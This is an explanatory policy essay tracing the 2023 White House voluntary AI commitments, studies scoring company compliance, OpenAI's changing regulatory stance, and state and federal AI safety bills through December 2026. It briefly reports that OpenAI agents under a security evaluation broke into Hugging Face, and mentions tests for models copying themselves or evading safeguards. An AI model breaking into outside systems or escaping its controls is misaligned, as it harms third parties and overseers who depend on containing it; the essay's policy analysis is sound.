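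"Current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day a model comes out. On the first reading, the threshold stays at GPT-4, and the leading models of later years all exceed it. On the second, the threshold rises with the industry, and a company would not have to report on a new model that is only the second best in the world. The examples support the first reading because they name particular models of 2023, but they do not settle the question.

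Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House then changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. This made sense for firms that were not trying to beat GPT-4, since the July wording might never have applied to them. But a small company could now be expected to report on a model that would have been exempt at OpenAI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

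In a second clause, the companies say they intend the commitments to stay in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The commitments have no fixed end date, and a change of president does not release the companies from them. But the clause doesn't specify whose regulations count or how many of the eight subjects they must cover, so it is unclear whether a state law on safety reports would be enough to end them.

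### How people responded in July 2023

Most specialists welcomed the commitments as a beginning. Scharre called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. Fist thought the list of seven signatories was more impressive than it looked, because it included most of the companies able to build a frontier system. He wanted companies to have a way to prove they had done enough, especially on security, where a company can adopt a measure that fails to prevent theft.

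In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, written for New America's Open Technology Institute, Morar and Trivedi (2023) gave the companies some credit for making reasonably detailed promises but found the promises vague on accountability, enforcement and deadlines. They asked for target dates, interim reports, independent audits and agreed consequences for failure. They also objected that companies would consult civil society groups only when they chose to. Because American legislation might take a long time, they did not want companies to treat the promises as a stopgap.

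The promises may be partly enforceable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and that it has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one. The commission could use that power against a company that promised a safety report and published nothing, but it would be much harder to show that a company had deceived the public about "empowering" a team.

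David Evan Harris (2024) made a different objection in Senate testimony: a company that restrains itself loses out to its competitors. In 2018 Facebook reduced the number of viral videos it showed, TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook and Instagram then promoted the same kind of video to win back users. The White House commitments only partly guard against this. All the leading American developers of July 2023 signed them, but nothing stops one from doing less than the others.

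### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned phrases from the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies using only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team then settled the rest. This agreement is moderate, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

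The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4 points, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 67% |
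| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 100% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% |
| Public reports | 64% | 71% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient evidence that OpenAI had a programme for detecting insider threats, had empowered a trust and safety team, or supported efforts to help citizens understand AI. No company earned the point on helping citizens. OpenAI missed two other points, both on public reporting, because it did not describe the limitations of its o1 model comprehensively and listed prohibited uses without listing appropriate ones.

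The study gives two averages for weight security, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure includes all three points for Palantir, which the researchers awarded by default because they did not consider it a developer of frontier models. If Palantir scores zero, the average is 17%. The lower figure is more sensible because Palantir did not earn its points by protecting model weights.

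Default points also inflate the watermarking score. Half the companies made no models that produced sound or images, and most of those received full marks for that reason. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%.

Other scores are probably too harsh. The fourth commitment lets a company either create a bounty or include AI in an existing programme, but Wang and colleagues gave one point for each. Five companies did one of the two and scored 50%, although they had arguably kept the promise. If either option is enough, the average for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%. The study also scored each company's flagship model even when it was far from the frontier, as with Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model. Some of the zeros are therefore for models that the July 2023 wording never covered.

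The study's main limitation is that a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, and they have good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights. But undisclosed work doesn't satisfy the sixth commitment, because the companies had promised to publish. Only five of the 16 published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is the study's best evidence of broken promises, although some of the other 11 companies could still say that their models were out of scope.

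The study also doesn't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores for the same companies from before July 2023. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and everyone else 41%. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, which accounts for at most 7 of the 33 percentage points separating members from non-members.

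Journalists reached similar conclusions using less systematic methods. For the first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research but less on sharing information and reporting. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, is quoted by the school as seeing some good practices in the companies' own products but nothing close to good governance.

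Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published around the same time, was more critical. It relied partly on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. He found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the first commitment names. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, a possible precursor to self-copying. Transformer also repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A checklist of public documents would not show whether testing was rushed, since a company gets the same point for a hurried test as for a careful one.

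Stein-Perlman and Wang's team also disagree about whether OpenAI's bug bounty covered problems with the models themselves. Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that it didn't, but Wang's team gave OpenAI full marks for including them. The team cites an OpenAI document from 2023, so the programme's later growth doesn't explain the difference. If Stein-Perlman is right, OpenAI's score drops to 24, which ties it with Anthropic for first place.

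### GPT-4.1 and the missing safety report

OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family of models on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. TechCrunch, excerpted in AllSides (2025), reported that none had appeared by the next morning and that OpenAI did not seem to be planning one. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". Yet OpenAI had said GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

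Whether this broke the sixth commitment depends on how the scope clause is read. If the clause covers any model more powerful than GPT-4, it almost certainly covered GPT-4.1, and OpenAI should have published a report if the release was significant. If it covers only models more powerful than any on the market at the time of release, OpenAI did not have to publish one, because more powerful models were already on sale. OpenAI's explanation fits the second reading. The first is closer to the text, and it would be strange for a transparency commitment to exempt a popular new model simply because a better one exists.

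The omission did not become a general practice. OpenAI published a report on two other models, o3 and o4-mini, in the same week, and has continued to publish reports with later releases. Its report on GPT-5.1 added tests for signs of psychosis or mania in users and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

The o3 report was the first to use a new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for monitoring catastrophic risks. The framework addresses what a company should do when a test goes badly, which the commitments left open. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but it dropped that limit on 15 April 2025, the day after GPT-4.1 came out, as Fortune (2025) reported. Some experts praised the new version for its clearer risk categories and its greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Others,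 including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

The o3 report shows how the framework works. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed test results for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and decided that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of these areas. These tests and thresholds are much more specific than anything in the White House text. But OpenAI sets the thresholds, reviews the results and can rewrite the policy, so the framework has the same weakness as the commitments.

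### Do the companies still acknowledge the commitments?

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour them. By August 2025 Anthropic was again listing them fourth among its voluntary commitments, as it had in November 2024.

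Even so, Anthropic now describes its safety practices largely in terms of newer commitments. Its page, updated in July 2026, labels each practice with the commitments it serves. The labels name a G7 code of conduct, companies' pledges at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and several later agreements, but not the 2023 White House list. The list was already missing in 2024, so its absence is not a sign that Anthropic has abandoned it. The newer agreements overlap with the list so heavily that the company has little need to cite it.

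OpenAI's post still includes the full text of the eight commitments, which were never legally binding. By 2026, critics could cite binding law instead. That February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating a California law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the accusation, and the state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

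## Which proposals became law by December 2026, and how OpenAI's position changed

SB 53, the California law in that dispute, is one of three state measures that put parts of the July 2023 paper into legislation, mainly those on standards and reporting. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and no American law requires a licence to build or release a model. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency in 2023 but later came to oppose requiring government approval for releases. Since June 2026 it has asked for compulsory government testing, but without a government veto.

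### Federal reporting and the fight over SB 1047

Reporting was the first of the paper's building blocks to reach federal policy. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than four months after the paper appeared. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the paper's example threshold, and to share their red-teaming results and measures for protecting the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

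The order did not stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly in its tests. It also depended on the president's support, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

California's SB 1047 went further on enforcement. The 2024 bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and outside auditors, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves instead of applying for a licence, and the state attorney general could have sued them afterwards.

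OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an August 2024 letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that frontier safety was a federal matter and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. IBM's Christina Montgomery had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023.

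In his letter, Kwon objected to a state making the rules. In May 2025 Altman also rejected the strongest federal option, a system of prior approval. Senator Ted Cruz asked him what a European-style system of that kind would do to America's position in AI, and Altman said it would be disastrous.

### Three states make safety plans and reports compulsory

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Developers above the threshold of 10^26 training operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Companies had promised the White House similar reports in 2023, but California can fine developers that don't comply.

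"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed common standards independent of any one developer. SB 53 lets each company choose its own risk thresholds, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it does penalise companies that don't follow the frameworks they publish.

New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in a July 2026 post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that California created the basic disclosure rules, New York adopted the approach, and Illinois added independent audits.

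OpenAI now supports all three and calls the process "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress later turns into a national one. This is a clear but limited change from the 2024 letter. Lehane warned states against "mission creep" and wanted federal experts to handle highly technical reviews and national security risks. So OpenAI accepts disclosure and audit rules from the states but wants model testing left to the federal government.

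The European Union went further than any American state. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model falls in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says it was the first US company to sign the accompanying code of practice.

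### OpenAI's blueprint: compulsory tests without a veto

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, who was in Washington that week, urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval and to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing.

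In the same week, OpenAI released *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, should evaluate the most capable ones before public release. Testing would become compulsory once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the deployment decision, publish the findings and explain its response.

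OpenAI also wanted yearly independent audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and security rules for unreleased model weights. Several of these measures would turn the 2023 promises into legal duties. OpenAI wrote that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". Under its proposal, Congress would override state laws on the same risks once the federal system was in place.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a clause-by-clause analysis of the blueprint, found a problem with that last step. Congress can override state laws at once, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and there are few qualified auditors. If Congress overrode state laws first, SB 53 would stop applying before the federal system worked.

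### How compulsory testing differs from a licence

Suppose CAISI tests a new model and finds that it would give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Under the deployment licence proposed in the July paper, the regulator could refuse permission and keep the model off the market. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could disagree with CAISI and release the model anyway, provided it published the finding and its own reply. It might be sued if people were harmed. Khan thinks this approach is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo them.

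A slow licensing office delays a release, whereas under OpenAI's plan the developer may release the model without penalty if CAISI misses a legal deadline. A House draft from June implied a CAISI budget of about $100 million a year, or $20 million for each of the roughly five frontier laboratories that Khan counts. CAISI would also have to write standards and certify auditors from that budget. Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic release. That seems better because companies would still know their maximum wait, and a model could not be released simply because an overworked agency fell behind.

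Anthropic did not share OpenAI's objection to a veto. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

There is a serious argument for withholding the power, since a single office that held it could have bad reasons for keeping a model from the public. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies as entities, called OpenAI's plan reasonable. He thought a civilian agency testing mostly in the open was less likely to become a licensing office than the classified process in Trump's order. The blogger thezvi, who quoted Ball in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, doubted that the formal limit would matter much, because if a test result was alarming enough, the executive branch would act with or without explicit authority and the laboratories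 would cooperate.

Events in 2026 support that view. The government was already blocking or delaying releases without a licensing law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and how the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI had only a peripheral part in these decisions. Transformer attributes the outcome in the Anthropic case to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

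In August the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules are private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It matches the July 2023 paper more closely than any other bill OpenAI has partly endorsed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties under the bill that increase with a company's size.

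Under the bill, any developer that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious safety incidents. A developer that also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire a government-licensed private organisation to assess its safety continuously. AI developers themselves would not need a licence under the bill.

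The assessor would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the model passes if its expected benefits are larger. The test sets no upper limit on risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a very large risk. The test also depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably, as Carpenter and Ezell pointed out about AI in general.

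Companies could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of such a risk. That might be better than export controls for a company in the position Anthropic was in.

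| Law, bill or proposal | Main duties | Who judges the risk | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment licence in the July 2023 paper | Meet safety standards | Regulator | Yes, by refusing permission |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Report large training runs and test results | Developer | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Developer | No |
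| Trump's June 2026 order | Voluntary testing for up to 30 days | Government testers | No formal veto |
| OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint | Compulsory testing, audits, incident reports | CAISI advises, developer decides | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Safety framework, audits, incident reports | Developer, with outside assessors for the largest | Temporarily, in an emergency |

In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented this, because the harm occurred during testing. That limitation of release rules was one of the paper's reasons for considering development licences. The FRONTIER Act would cover part of the period before release by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally and by allowing an emergency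 order to stop development.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closes one gap that worried Anderljung and colleagues in 2023. The bill's 10^26 threshold applies to the total of the original training and any later training that a developer adds, so a company that took an open-weight model just below the threshold and trained it past that point would be covered. But officials could only raise the threshold, while Anderljung and colleagues had wanted to lower it as algorithms improved.

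The July version would also have overridden state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, including SB 53. An earlier draft would have limited this to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

In September OpenAI became more insistent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he didn't propose giving an agency the power to order a stop.

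He also endorsed four California bills. Two concerned independent assessors and auditors, and a third protected children who use companion chatbots. The fourth would require gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders, which the July 2023 paper had also favoured.

Lehane did not ask Congress in the post to require alignment evaluations before deployment, although The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that OpenAI wanted this. He described such an evaluation as a step OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, which had to go through it before wider use inside the company.

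On 15 September he backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. OpenAI had already asked for such audits in its June blueprint, so the new step was supporting them in a bill, though it backed only parts of that bill.

### Evidence or self-interest?

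OpenAI attributes the change to AI improving faster than expected. Lehane acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills and had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. He also proposed a rule that would bind OpenAI itself, requiring companies to promptly notify an organisation if a model got past its security controls during testing and seriously compromised its systems or data. A company interested only in lighter regulation would have had little reason to propose this so soon after the Hugging Face break-in.

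The Next Web's commercial explanation is that large laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, so a law would cost them little, while a smaller competitor would have to build a compliance department. This is less convincing for the FRONTIER Act, because its main duties start at $1 billion in AI spending. A growing company would still face new costs when it crossed that threshold, as Khan notes about OpenAI's similar proposal. The Next Web also points to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules and is backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his own money rather than the company's.

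Required approval is the one regulatory power OpenAI kept opposing, and that opposition is the better evidence for self-interest. In 2023 Altman proposed licences for future systems much more capable than GPT-4. If evidence about capabilities were driving the company's position, its support for licences should have grown as those systems arrived, but Altman opposed required approval in both 2025 and 2026. OpenAI also had a practical reason to want a law by then, because the administration had already held up GPT-5.6. Compulsory testing with a deadline and no veto would give the company more certainty than what Lehane called "an undefined federal process".

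The jump in capabilities plausibly explains OpenAI's urgency in September, but not why the company rejects a power it once requested. The commercial explanation accounts for that rejection better. A sincere fear of political interference could also explain it, particularly after the disputes over Mythos and Fable, but Altman changed his mind before those disputes.

### Congress and the White House in December 2026

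Congress did not act quickly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus in mid-September and that the president still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that the chance to legislate before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

The White House turned to another set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the end of September. It covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball described it as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the commitment's goals, according to Political Wire's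 *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The pact includes the audits and target dates that critics of the 2023 commitments had asked for, but it is still not legally binding.

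Stronger bills appeared in the same week. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent assessors and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This is the deployment licence of the July 2023 paper.
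- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities.

All three would let the government block dangerous models, a power Altman had urged Congress in June not to create. None would override stronger state laws, so OpenAI would not get the single national standard it wanted.

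Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest but note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the Act passed in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control.
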